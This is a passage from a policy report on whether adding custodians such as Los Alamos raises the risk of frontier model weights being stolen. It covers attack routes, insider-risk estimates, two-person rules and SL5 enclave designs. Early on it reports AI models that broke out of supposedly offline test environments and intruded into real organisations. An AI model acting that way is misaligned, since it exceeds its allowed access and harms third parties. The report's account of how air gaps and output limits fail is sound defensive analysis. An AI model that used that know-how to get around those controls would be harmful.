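| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens or plants people, or puts pressure on the organisation | New staff and managers |

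On this reading, 22 of the 38 routes mostly grow with the number of sites, 13 are mostly shared, and the three supply-chain routes are a mix. The number of routes does not measure risk, since one easy route can matter more than ten hard ones. RAND considers eight of the 38 likely to be feasible only for states.

The count suggests that common equipment is a weaker argument for adding custodians than it first appears. Even when two sites run identical chips and software, more than half of the routes depend on things they can't share, such as doors, passwords and people. A government supercomputer may also use different chips from a commercial data centre, or the laboratory's own software, in which case some of the 13 shared routes become new ones too.

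Good security at the new site can close many of these routes, but protecting the weights requires closing nearly all of them. RAND stresses that investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. A laboratory with excellent guards can still lose the weights through carelessly handled backups.

Attackers can also try many sites with less effort, because AI systems can now carry out intrusions themselves. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a campaign that began with a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend; the company's log of it contained more than 17,000 events. Anthropic's *Investigating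 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar behaviour by the company's own models during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. One of them scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a company it could break into with basic techniques. If attacks need less human labour, more attackers can try every custodian, so the number of custodians matters more than when an attacker picks only the weakest.

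### What RAND's advice on centralising copies covers

RAND considers centralising copies on a few monitored systems a critical part of SL2 because many other protections depend on it. A security team can't watch, update or delete copies it doesn't know about.

The rule is stricter at higher levels. SL2 allows researchers to copy the weights to other servers inside the organisation if every copy has the same protections and the security team either prevents improper copies or regularly searches for them. At SL3, employees can no longer make their own copies, and the weights stay in a few centrally managed places.

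This advice doesn't settle whether to add a new custodian, though opponents can cite it. RAND accepts that a developer may need separate copies for training, research and production, and even at SL4 it allows several protected setups, each with its own copy. One of the five environments it set out to protect is a separate organisation running the model on its own premises. RAND objects to copies that are badly guarded or untracked, and it gives no maximum number.

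Monitoring is the harder problem when a second organisation holds a copy. A developer can search its own network for stray files and compare logs from all its sites. It probably can't do that on a laboratory's classified network, where its staff may not even be allowed to see the logs. The laboratory would have to do the work itself and tell the developer what it found. If it does this well, there are two well-run systems instead of one, which is within the spirit of RAND's advice, but otherwise the laboratory's copy is the kind RAND warns about, even if its physical security is strong.

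### Softer partners and a higher price for attacking

Jacob Wentz supports partnerships between AI companies and the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, including those that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, but he thinks the partnerships widen the attack surface. He makes this argument in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.

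The government wants laboratories, companies and universities to share scientific data through a common system, the American Science Cloud. Wentz argues that each new partner or cloud connection gives attackers another way in, and that some partners will have worse security than others. As the laboratories become harder to break into, attackers have more reason to target the partners instead, and they can take valuable data from a company without breaking into a nuclear laboratory's systems. He points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

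This is a good argument against loosely connected partnerships, but it applies less well to a single copy of the weights because Wentz is mostly concerned with data that moves between many organisations. A laboratory could receive the weights once and keep them in an isolated building without connecting anyone else to them. Attackers who prefer soft targets would then go to the commercial sites, as they could before the laboratory had a copy. The partnership increases the risk of theft if it creates new soft targets, such as a contractor that prepares the files for the laboratory, or a less protected research network where staff test the model before moving it to the classified one.

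Wentz notes that although the classified nuclear systems are on closed, air-gapped networks, much of the AI work around them takes place in less restricted environments. The laboratory's copy could be in either kind of environment, and the marginal risk would be very different in each.

Wentz also argues that the nuclear setting makes an attack riskier for the attacker. If a foreign service breaks into a laboratory to steal a commercial AI model, the United States might take it for an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and respond much more forcefully than it would to the same theft from a company. That risk may protect the laboratory's copy in a way that no commercial data centre can match.

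How much protection this gives is hard to judge. It should deter a state that expects to be caught, but intelligence services usually plan not to be, and Wentz himself says that it is hard to establish who was behind a cyberattack. The nuclear setting could also attract attackers, since one intrusion might yield both a frontier model and information about nuclear work. Wentz also worries that, if deterrence fails, a government could mistake ordinary commercial espionage for something worse and retaliate. The nuclear setting might therefore count as an advantage if only the chance of theft matters, but less clearly so if the consequences of a failed or misunderstood theft matter too.

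### Cases in which an outside party was the weak point

The clearest evidence that recipients affect the risk comes from models that leaked after their developers shared them. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, anyone could download a copy from the internet. RAND cites The Verge's March 2023 report of the leak.

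In a January 2024 GamesBeat article that RAND cites, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model, which Mistral had distributed quite openly. He also said that the file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies it. Brown and colleagues consider watermarks a cheap and reasonably robust way to trace stolen weights. If a developer gives every custodian a differently marked copy, it has a good chance of learning whose copy leaked.

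Neither company treated its model as a closely guarded secret. Meta sent the weights to many researchers, any one of whom could pass the files on. The two leaks are therefore poor evidence about a laboratory that keeps one copy in a guarded building.

In a more recent case, in April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company was trying to restrict. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from another company, Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had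 found no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

The group was able to use the model but did not obtain its weights. Still, the case shows how an attacker can combine small leaks from different companies, which is close to what Wentz fears.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a security executive who thought a leak was bound to happen because Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. Lindner may be right in general, but the reported route went through a contractor working for Anthropic, whom it could have hired even if it had shared the model with nobody. Refusing a new custodian doesn't reduce the risk from a developer's own vendors.

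A case from autumn 2026 did involve weights. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for its customers, discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In November it confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, according to *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news article (林, 2026). On 24 October the intruders had also exploited a security incident at one of Fireworks' cloud suppliers to get into Fireworks' development machines.

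林 does not say which models were involved. Fireworks mainly serves open models and customers' own versions of them, so there is no sign that a leading closed model was among them, and incomplete weights may be of little use. Still, this is the kind of breach that opponents of further custodians worry about. A customer trusted a host, the host relied on another company, and the attackers got in through a problem at that company.

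### What the public record can and cannot show

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed weight theft as of December 2025, though they mention other reported breaches at leading AI companies. The Fireworks case is the closest thing to a confirmed theft since then. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm the theft of a leading closed model's complete weights.

This record is mildly reassuring about thieves who would publish or sell what they took. It is much weaker evidence about foreign intelligence services. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public.

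Recent events suggest that victims often don't know they have been attacked. When Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real organisations, neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed anything. The earliest intrusion was in April, and Anthropic itself discovered the intrusions only in late July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. A frontier developer would probably be better at detecting intrusions than these organisations, which were not AI companies guarding their most valuable files. But a skilled spy would try to hide, which the models did not, and so would be harder to detect.

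Undetected thefts greatly reduce what the record can rule out. In the earlier example of 50 years of combined custody, a theft rate above about 6% per site per year looked unlikely. Nobody knows what fraction of thefts becomes public, but if it is only one in five, the same record is compatible with a rate of about 30%.

Secrecy also distorts the comparison between developers and recipients. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are famous because someone posted the files online. A spy who copied weights from a developer's data centre would leave no such public evidence. Recipients would therefore look less secure in the public record even if developers had lost more models.

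## How a new site enlarges the pool of insiders

Insiders are already past the defences that keep outsiders away, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The risk added by a new laboratory's staff depends on how many of them could take the weights and how likely each one is to try.

### Who becomes an insider

The new insiders have very different jobs, and many of them have no direct way to copy the weights.

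| People at the new site | What they usually do | Whether they can copy the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System administrators | Run the machines, manage accounts and sometimes hold the encryption keys | Often, and sometimes without help |
| Researchers with direct access | Run their own code on the weights | Yes, unless the site limits what leaves the machine |
| Other users | Send the model questions and read its answers | No |
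| Facility staff | Guard, clean and repair the building | Not directly, but they can plant a device or let someone in |
| Contractors | Anything from fixing the cooling to running the servers | It depends on the job |
| Officials who oversee the work | Approve projects and set the rules | Rarely themselves, but some can order a copy |

A person who can only query the model has no access to the weight files. A laboratory with 1,000 users and ten people who can copy the weights therefore adds ten people to the group that matters most for theft.

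Attackers can use repair workers to get inside a secure site. RAND cites a Yahoo News report about Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant had no internet connection, so the attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get a mechanic inside with a USB device. Officials can also be a weak point. RAND's list of attacks includes investors or partners pressuring an organisation into giving them access, and leaders knowingly selling it.

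RAND's SL3 standard allows up to 20 people to copy the weights, up to 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 to run their own code under an output limit. If a laboratory adopts the same limits as the developer, the combined limit on people who can make copies doubles to 40, even though both organisations meet the standard.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers count how many of their employees and contractors can query a model, how many can train it further and how many can access its weights. The last count should cover retired models that are still highly capable. The paper also recommends that companies give these figures to regulators in confidence, since the details could help a thief. A developer could ask a laboratory for the same counts before sending it a copy of the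 weights.

### How the risk grows with the number of people

The formula for insiders has the same form as the one for independent sites. Suppose each of k people has a chance q of stealing the weights, or helping someone else steal them, in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a developer has 1,000 insiders, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the overall chance of theft that year is about 1.0%. If a laboratory then adds 200 people who are each half as likely to steal, perhaps because the government has vetted them, the overall chance rises by 0.1 percentage points, to about 1.1%.

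The laboratory adds about a tenth to the insider risk because it has a fifth as many people at half the risk each. This proportion stays roughly the same for any small q. If q is 1 in 10,000, the total insider risk rises from 9.5% to 10.4%.

This calculation treats all 1,200 people as equally able to steal the weights. If only 20 people at the developer can copy them and the laboratory allows 40 of its 200 staff to do so, the laboratory doubles the risk from people who can copy, even if each of them poses half the risk of their counterparts at the developer. If it allows only four, it adds a tenth. The number of people who can copy the weights is therefore a much better guide to the added risk than the size of the staff.

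The formula also fits insiders who volunteer better than those who are recruited. Every new employee is one more person who might decide to steal, but a foreign service can pursue only so many recruits at once, so a larger staff mostly gives it a better choice of targets. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, a study for the US Defense Department, examined 67 Americans who had begun espionage-related offences since 1990. Of these, 60% volunteered, while foreign services, relatives or friends recruited the rest.

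Recruiters also have more ways to persuade people than many employers assume. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide which country he works for and adapt his story to the target's beliefs. For example, he might tell an engineer who thinks AI is advancing too quickly that the theft would slow it down.

### Base rates from known spies

Herbig's 67 offenders are a starting point for estimating q. They began offending over a span of 26 years, or about 2.6 a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) reported that the number of people with clearances fell by more than 635,000, or 12.3%, in fiscal 2014. That implies about 4.5 million people held clearances at the end of the year, somewhat below the 4.9 million in an earlier official count quoted in Judicial Watch's *Top secret government bigger than ever*. Dividing 2.6 by 4.5 million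 gives a yearly rate of about 1 new offender per 1.7 million people with clearances.

At that rate, 200 laboratory staff would have about a 0.01% chance a year of including a known spy, a small fraction of the 0.5% that the earlier examples assumed for all thefts from a hardened laboratory. Taken literally, this would mean that insiders add almost nothing to the risk of theft.

The estimate is too high in one respect, because a growing share of the offenders held no clearance and so don't belong in a rate for cleared people. Larger flaws make it too low. It leaves out everyone investigators never caught, and it spreads the offenders over millions of people, most of whom probably hold nothing that a foreign service would pay much for. Many of those people never saw secrets. Most of the people who lost clearances in 2014, for example, were eligible for classified information but had no access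 to it. The *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* also counts people with access separately from those who were only eligible.

Suppose investigators catch one spy in ten, and all the spies come from the tenth of cleared people with the most valuable access. The yearly rate of spying in that tenth is then about 1 in 17,000, and a group of 200 such people has just over a 1% chance each year of including a spy. Both assumptions are plausible guesses, and together they raise the estimate a hundredfold, from almost zero to twice the laboratory's assumed total.

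Other figures do not narrow the range much. The Cato Institute (2021) estimated that a foreign-born person in the United States had a 1 in 2.2 million chance per year of committing an espionage-related crime and being discovered. That is close to the figure for cleared Americans, but it covers all foreign-born people, from farm workers to engineers, and it also leaves out undetected spies. Companies were the victims in 16.3% of Cato's cases.

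Even the number of cleared people is uncertain. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 305 statistics that officials used to oversee clearances at seven agencies. The sample included counts of clearance holders, and 63% of the statistics were inaccurate or incomplete. Still, an error in these counts matters far less than not knowing how many spies go undetected.

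### Grimes's model of leaks

Some estimates of how long a group can keep a secret use the same formula as the insider calculation. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) examined whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. He assumed that each member had a small, constant chance of exposing the secret, by accident or on purpose. He estimated that chance from the group sizes and times before exposure in real scandals.

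PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, involved 30,000 people and ran for about six years before the leak, which gives an estimated yearly chance of roughly 4 in a million that any one person would leak. At that rate, the chance of a leak among 1,000 people is 0.4% a year, and another 200 people would add about 0.08 percentage points.

The estimate depends heavily on which scandal is used. A case of flawed forensic work at the FBI, which involved about 500 people over the same six years, gave a chance per person about 60 times higher. The estimate also depends on who counts as an insider. The figure of 30,000 was roughly the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA). If only 1,000 of them knew about PRISM, the chance per person would be 30 times higher. A laboratory faces the same problem when it decides whether to count its users or only the people who can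 copy the weights.

Critics object that the model leaves out secrets that were kept, so the true chance of exposure could be lower. They also found that the original mathematics wrongly let the total chance of past exposure fall as members of the group died. Grimes's 2021 version, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this mistake by adding up the risk over time. It still assumes that people act independently and that their chance of talking never changes, though a dismissal or a debt can change it suddenly.

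Grimes's model supports the basic point that risk grows with the number of people, but his figure of 4 in a million is not a usable estimate of weight theft. Many leakers want to expose something they think is wrong, and they only need to know about it. Someone who steals weights needs access to the files, and there may be no wrongdoing to expose.

### What governments can check that companies cannot

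Supporters of government custody have good reason to expect more from vetted staff. According to GAO, US agencies investigate each applicant, decide whether to grant eligibility, and then vet the person continuously. Between full investigations, they check for new warning signs, such as arrests or serious debts. Some posts also require a polygraph. Agencies can search records that companies can't see, and an applicant who lies to investigators commits a federal crime.

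Companies have fewer legal powers but can still do a lot to vet their staff. For SL3, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. For SL4, it adds occasional integrity tests. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or a new law to go further. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, proposes that the government vet and clear everyone who works on the riskiest models. If that happened, a laboratory would lose much of its advantage over a developer in staff vetting.

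The companies are already hiring people who know how foreign intelligence services work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites data from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. A former Secret Service agent quoted by Ma says there are not enough experienced people to meet demand, so a new custodian may struggle to build a good team.

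*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch its own staff in "internal risk" roles. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities have applied to work there and that it expects more to try.

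It is too early to know whether the new teams will catch insiders. Ma reports that in autumn 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason to limit employees' access more tightly.

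EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relays a finding that security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five. If that scale is RAND's, a company just below level three has not reached the first level that covers insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said stopping sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

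Government staff can also face heavier penalties. In the United States, giving national defence secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence, while stealing a company's trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries a maximum of 15 years. But commercial weights do not become defence secrets just because they are in a government building, so the heavier law might not apply. Herbig also found that espionage sentences had generally been shorter since 1990.

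No public study seems to measure how much a clearance lowers the risk per person, so the halving in the worked example is an assumption. RAND mentions Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her through her opposition to American policy in Central America, a motive that a check of debts and arrests would miss.

### Four thefts by trusted employees

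The best-known recent leaks from American intelligence came from people with clearances. Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access at the NSA, took about 1.5 million documents, according to a 2016 review by the House intelligence committee. He began the mass downloads in July 2012, and nobody stopped him before newspapers started to publish in June 2013. The committee mainly blamed Snowden, but it also thought the NSA had done too little since the leak to prevent another theft on that scale.

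Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole many of the agency's hacking tools in April 2016. The CIA learned of the theft almost a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material as "Vault 7". An internal task force estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. A frontier model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which is within that range. The task force blamed shared administrator passwords, poor control of removable drives and a system that did not monitor its users. It also concluded that the CIA might still not know about the loss if the thief had secretly given the data to a foreign state.

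Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He shared classified material in online chat groups for more than a year before his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job. Some of them deliberately withheld part of what they knew, and he kept his access.

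His unit was not unusual in missing signs like these. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that led to convictions for taking data. PERSEREC, the department's personnel security research centre, has also studied how people behaved before their arrests, but only in publicly known cases.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, carried out a similar theft. From May 2022 he copied confidential text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres but did not include model weights. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, but discovered the earlier ones only after learning he had presented himself at a Beijing investor event as head of a Chinese start-up.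 By then about 19 months had passed since the first upload. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

These cases suggest that a clearance is a weak defence when one person has broad access and nobody checks what he does with it. A lack of vetting was not the main failure in any of them, and better monitoring or narrower access would probably have stopped Schulte and Teixeira much sooner.

The cases cannot show how often such thefts happen, or whether governments or companies suffer more of them. The three government thefts, like the model leaks, are known because the material appeared in public. Nobody has published how many people had the same access as Schulte or Ding and stole nothing, so the rate of theft among people with that access cannot be calculated. The agencies also changed their rules after the thefts, so even a complete count would partly reflect working conditions that no longer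 apply.

### Limiting what one person can do

Restricting access can reduce the risk much more than vetting. If vetting halves the chance that each person steals the weights, it halves the total risk. If a laboratory cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 20, the risk from copying falls by 90%.

A two-person rule, under which nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval, reduces the risk further. Suppose 20 people can make copies, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of wanting to steal. Without the rule, the chance that at least one tries in a given year is about 1 in 5,000. With the rule, a thief needs a partner, and 20 people form 190 possible pairs. If people turn to theft independently, the chance that both members of at least one pair do so in the same year is about 1 in 50 million.

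That figure is far too optimistic, because the second person may be careless. If one approver in 20 agrees without looking, the risk is about 1 in 100,000. That is still 20 times lower than without the rule, whereas vetting in the earlier example only halved the risk.

The two-person rule has to cover every route to the files. RAND warns against emergency overrides and other ways to bypass the second approval. At SL4, it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access, so that others can object. Thiergart and colleagues require two people for critical operations on the weights and in the rooms where staff handle protected information.

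The NSA's experience shows how hard such rules are to apply. After the Snowden leak, its director announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90%. A Pentagon audit in 2016 found that the agency had neither meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access nor fully installed software to monitor them. A laboratory's promise to use two-person rules is therefore worth testing before the laboratory receives the weights.

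A site can also let people work with the weights without being able to copy them. RAND describes an interface through which researchers train a model further by sending in data and corrections, but never receive the weights. The interface needs careful design, because a user could eventually collect all the weights through a function that reveals one at a time.

For more flexible work, RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte of results a month. One person would then need about 170 years to remove a two-terabyte model, or 20 months if they first compressed it by a factor of 100. Twenty people working together, or one person with 20 stolen logins, could remove the compressed version in a month. RAND therefore recommends capping the number of accounts and setting the limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

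Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people, but others thought this neither feasible nor justified. Interfaces like these make such a cut easier, because researchers can do useful work without being able to copy the weights. A laboratory that mainly wants to test the model's answers could limit the ability to copy to a handful of administrators under a two-person rule, but this would be harder for one that wants to study the model's inner workings.

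## What a hardened government laboratory stops and what it does not

Los Alamos National Laboratory runs a copy of OpenAI's o3, a closed model, on a classified supercomputer. This makes it the best available case for judging how much of the theft risk a hardened facility removes.

### How o3 reached Los Alamos

In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's newest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it there with researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft on the project and deploy "o1 or another o-series model".

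The weights of OpenAI's o3 seem to have arrived in May 2025. Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Hand delivery keeps the files off any network link, but somebody could still lose or steal the briefcases, and it is not public whether OpenAI encrypted the files.

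On 28 August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 for national security research, including work on how plutonium ages. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that oversees the three laboratories, published almost the same announcement. According to both, Venado moved to the classified network "earlier this year".

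Vox gives a different order of events, in which scientists first used the system for a wide range of research and the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network only in August. If so, o3's weights may have spent up to three months on a less protected machine. The laboratory's wording also allows for a move before May, in which case the weights were on the classified network from the start. OpenAI was selling access to o3 throughout this period, so copies also existed in commercial data centres.

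### Who can reach the files

Scientists at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT, and none of them needs access to the weight files. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start.

Much less is public about the people who do have access. OpenAI wrote that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety and that it would review how the laboratories used the model. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos appears to have said how many people can copy the weights, whether any of them work for OpenAI, how many backups exist, or what happens to the files when a newer model replaces o3. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders without the best guide to insider risk, which is the number of people who can copy the weights.

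Theft risk also depends on who holds the encryption keys. A developer can keep a cloud host from reading the weights by releasing the keys over a network only to chips it trusts. OpenAI can't do that with a machine that has no outside connection, so somebody at Los Alamos has to hold the keys or a device that contains them. An air-gapped laboratory is therefore probably a full custodian, even if the developer would prefer it to have a more limited role.

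### What each protection blocks

A site like Los Alamos has four main protections: an air gap, guarded rooms, vetted staff and help from counterintelligence officers. The table matches them to the nine categories into which RAND groups its 38 attack routes. The matching is this report's rough judgement, not RAND's.

| Protection | Categories it mainly blocks | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
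| Air gap | Attacks from outside that run unauthorised code, use stolen credentials, undermine access control, exploit badly configured systems or question the model | Software and devices that staff carry in, and anyone already on the network |
| Guarded and shielded rooms | Physical access, and signals that leak from the machines | People with permission to enter, and tampered equipment that the site itself installs |
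| Vetted staff | Human intelligence, such as planted employees | People who change after vetting, or whose motives leave no trace in records |
| Counterintelligence | Human intelligence, and some attacks through suppliers | Operations that no friendly service has noticed |

The air gap provides the most protection. The five categories in its row contain 20 of the 38 routes, and most of those depend on some connection to the target. A stolen password is of little use to a hacker abroad if the machine that accepts it isn't on the internet.

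Air gaps can still fail. In 2008 malicious software spread through classified American military networks after somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The clean-up took about 14 months, and William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, made the case public in 2010. Getting a small program in is much easier than getting two terabytes of weights out, though, because without an outside connection a person or a hidden device has to carry them away. Most thefts that could otherwise be done remotely therefore need an insider or a break-in, which the other three protections have to guard against.

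Guards and fences are a strong defense, but they can fail. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee and reached the outside of the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general blamed broken equipment and a poor response to alarms, so the case mainly shows that poor upkeep can go unnoticed at a site with an impressive design. The activists did not get inside the building, and a spy who wanted weights would also need to copy them and leave unnoticed.

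Counterintelligence is probably the hardest of the four for companies to copy. The Energy Department has its own counterintelligence office, which can work with the FBI and the intelligence agencies. If an American spy learns that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting at a laboratory, the laboratory can hear about it directly, whereas a company depends on the government deciding to tell it.

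None of the four deals well with supply chains. Venado is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, so it relies on manufacturers that also supply commercial data centres. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will also build Los Alamos's two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, on NVIDIA's next platform (NNSA, 2026). A flaw that NVIDIA or one of its suppliers introduced would enter the laboratory in an authorised delivery.

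### The inner boundary in the SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed public plan for protecting weights against top-priority state operations. It borrows heavily from classified facilities but adds a second boundary inside the air gap.

They call the outer area the SL5 network. It has no external connections but may cover several sites, including remote offices, if encrypted links join them. Every site has to meet the full standard, so even a remote office needs hardened, shielded rooms for any machine on the network. The network contains "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can work directly on the weights. Each enclave stays within one building complex, and no network may join two enclaves directly. If staff need to move more data out than the enclave's limit allows, they have to carry it on encrypted drives, much as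 OpenAI did with its briefcases.

The limit on outgoing data is the main new protection. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how fast data can leave, so a thief who has defeated every other defence still has to wait. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact limit to each organisation. If a two-terabyte model can be compressed by a factor of 100, the strongest compression discussed earlier, an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would carry the resulting 20 gigabytes in under three minutes. To make the theft take a year, the cap would have to be about 55 megabytes a day.

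That is enough for roughly nine million words of plain text, or 9,000 words a day for each of 1,000 users. Making the theft take ten years would limit each user to about 900 words a day. A laboratory whose staff mainly ask questions could work with 9,000 words a day each, but perhaps not with 900. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to save capacity, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

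The draft also allows software to run in an enclave only if staff have tested, approved and cryptographically signed it, and it bars anyone from writing and running code there interactively. This would seriously burden interpretability researchers, who typically try something, look at the result and change the code within minutes. Even approved programs may not be safe in combination. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could extract data by chaining together individually harmless operations, and that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

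For staff, the draft sets five sensitivity levels:

| Level | Who holds it or what it adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline company access, with a standard confidentiality agreement and a new check every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | A similar agreement, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
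| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights, with intensive monitoring, a new check every 13 months and restrictions after they leave |

Only people at the top level may enter the secure rooms without an escort.

A weapons laboratory already exceeds the draft's requirements in some respects. Its staff hold government security clearances, while the draft relies on a private form modelled on the government's disclosure form. Government contractors can also buy network encryptors certified by the NSA, which Thiergart and colleagues rank above the commercial ones they require. They may also be able to order some chips through a trusted government programme.

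In other respects, the draft goes further than the normal rules for a SCIF (a sealed intelligence room). Those rules require protected cabling only for unencrypted traffic, while the draft requires it for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure rooms. It also calls for shielded cabinets around the machines that process the weights, on top of the building's shielding.

Los Alamos also shares Venado with people in other cities, including Livermore staff in another state. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against state attackers, even with several encryptors in a row. Their design would allow a link that carries only questions and answers at a low, fixed rate. Whether Venado has such a limit is not public.

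### Centres that only run finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower and more secure kind of site, an SL5 facility that runs a trained model and does nothing else. The facility would split its system into strictly separated parts and connect them with data diodes, devices that physically let data flow in only one direction. Its designers would use formal methods, mathematical proofs about how a component behaves, for the most important parts.

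RAND thinks organisations can build such centres today with proven technology. That seems to conflict with its 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible, and with the SL5 task force's target of 2028 or 2029. Much of the difference probably comes from the new centres' limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints make the centres unsuitable for most purposes, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

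This design could work for a laboratory that only wants its scientists to query a model, but not for one that wants to retrain the model or study its internal workings, because fixed software rules out most experiments. Supporters of government custody can therefore point to a credible way to achieve very strong security, but only for querying, which is the use that least needs a local copy.

Official guidance is less advanced. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), on the computing environment of AI data centres. A summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), lists its main recommendations, which include continuously checking users and devices, limiting each person's access to what they need, using chips that can keep data encrypted during use, and requiring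 human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into service.

The draft leaves out fences, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff, which NIST plans to cover in related work. These account for most of the differences between a weapons laboratory and a commercial site, so the draft is not yet useful for comparing the two. It is also voluntary for companies. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held the same month, speakers presented the SL5 standard, a RAND standard for SL3, a federal framework for data-centre security and "AI705", which adapts the government's rules for classified rooms (SCIFs) to AI data centres. Several groups evidently think that these rules need changes before they suit model weights.

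### A network built to protect documents

One reason for those changes is that designers built classified networks mainly to keep foreign intelligence services away from a large number of secret documents while letting thousands of cleared people read the ones they needed. A model, by contrast, is one very large, valuable file that almost nobody needs to read.

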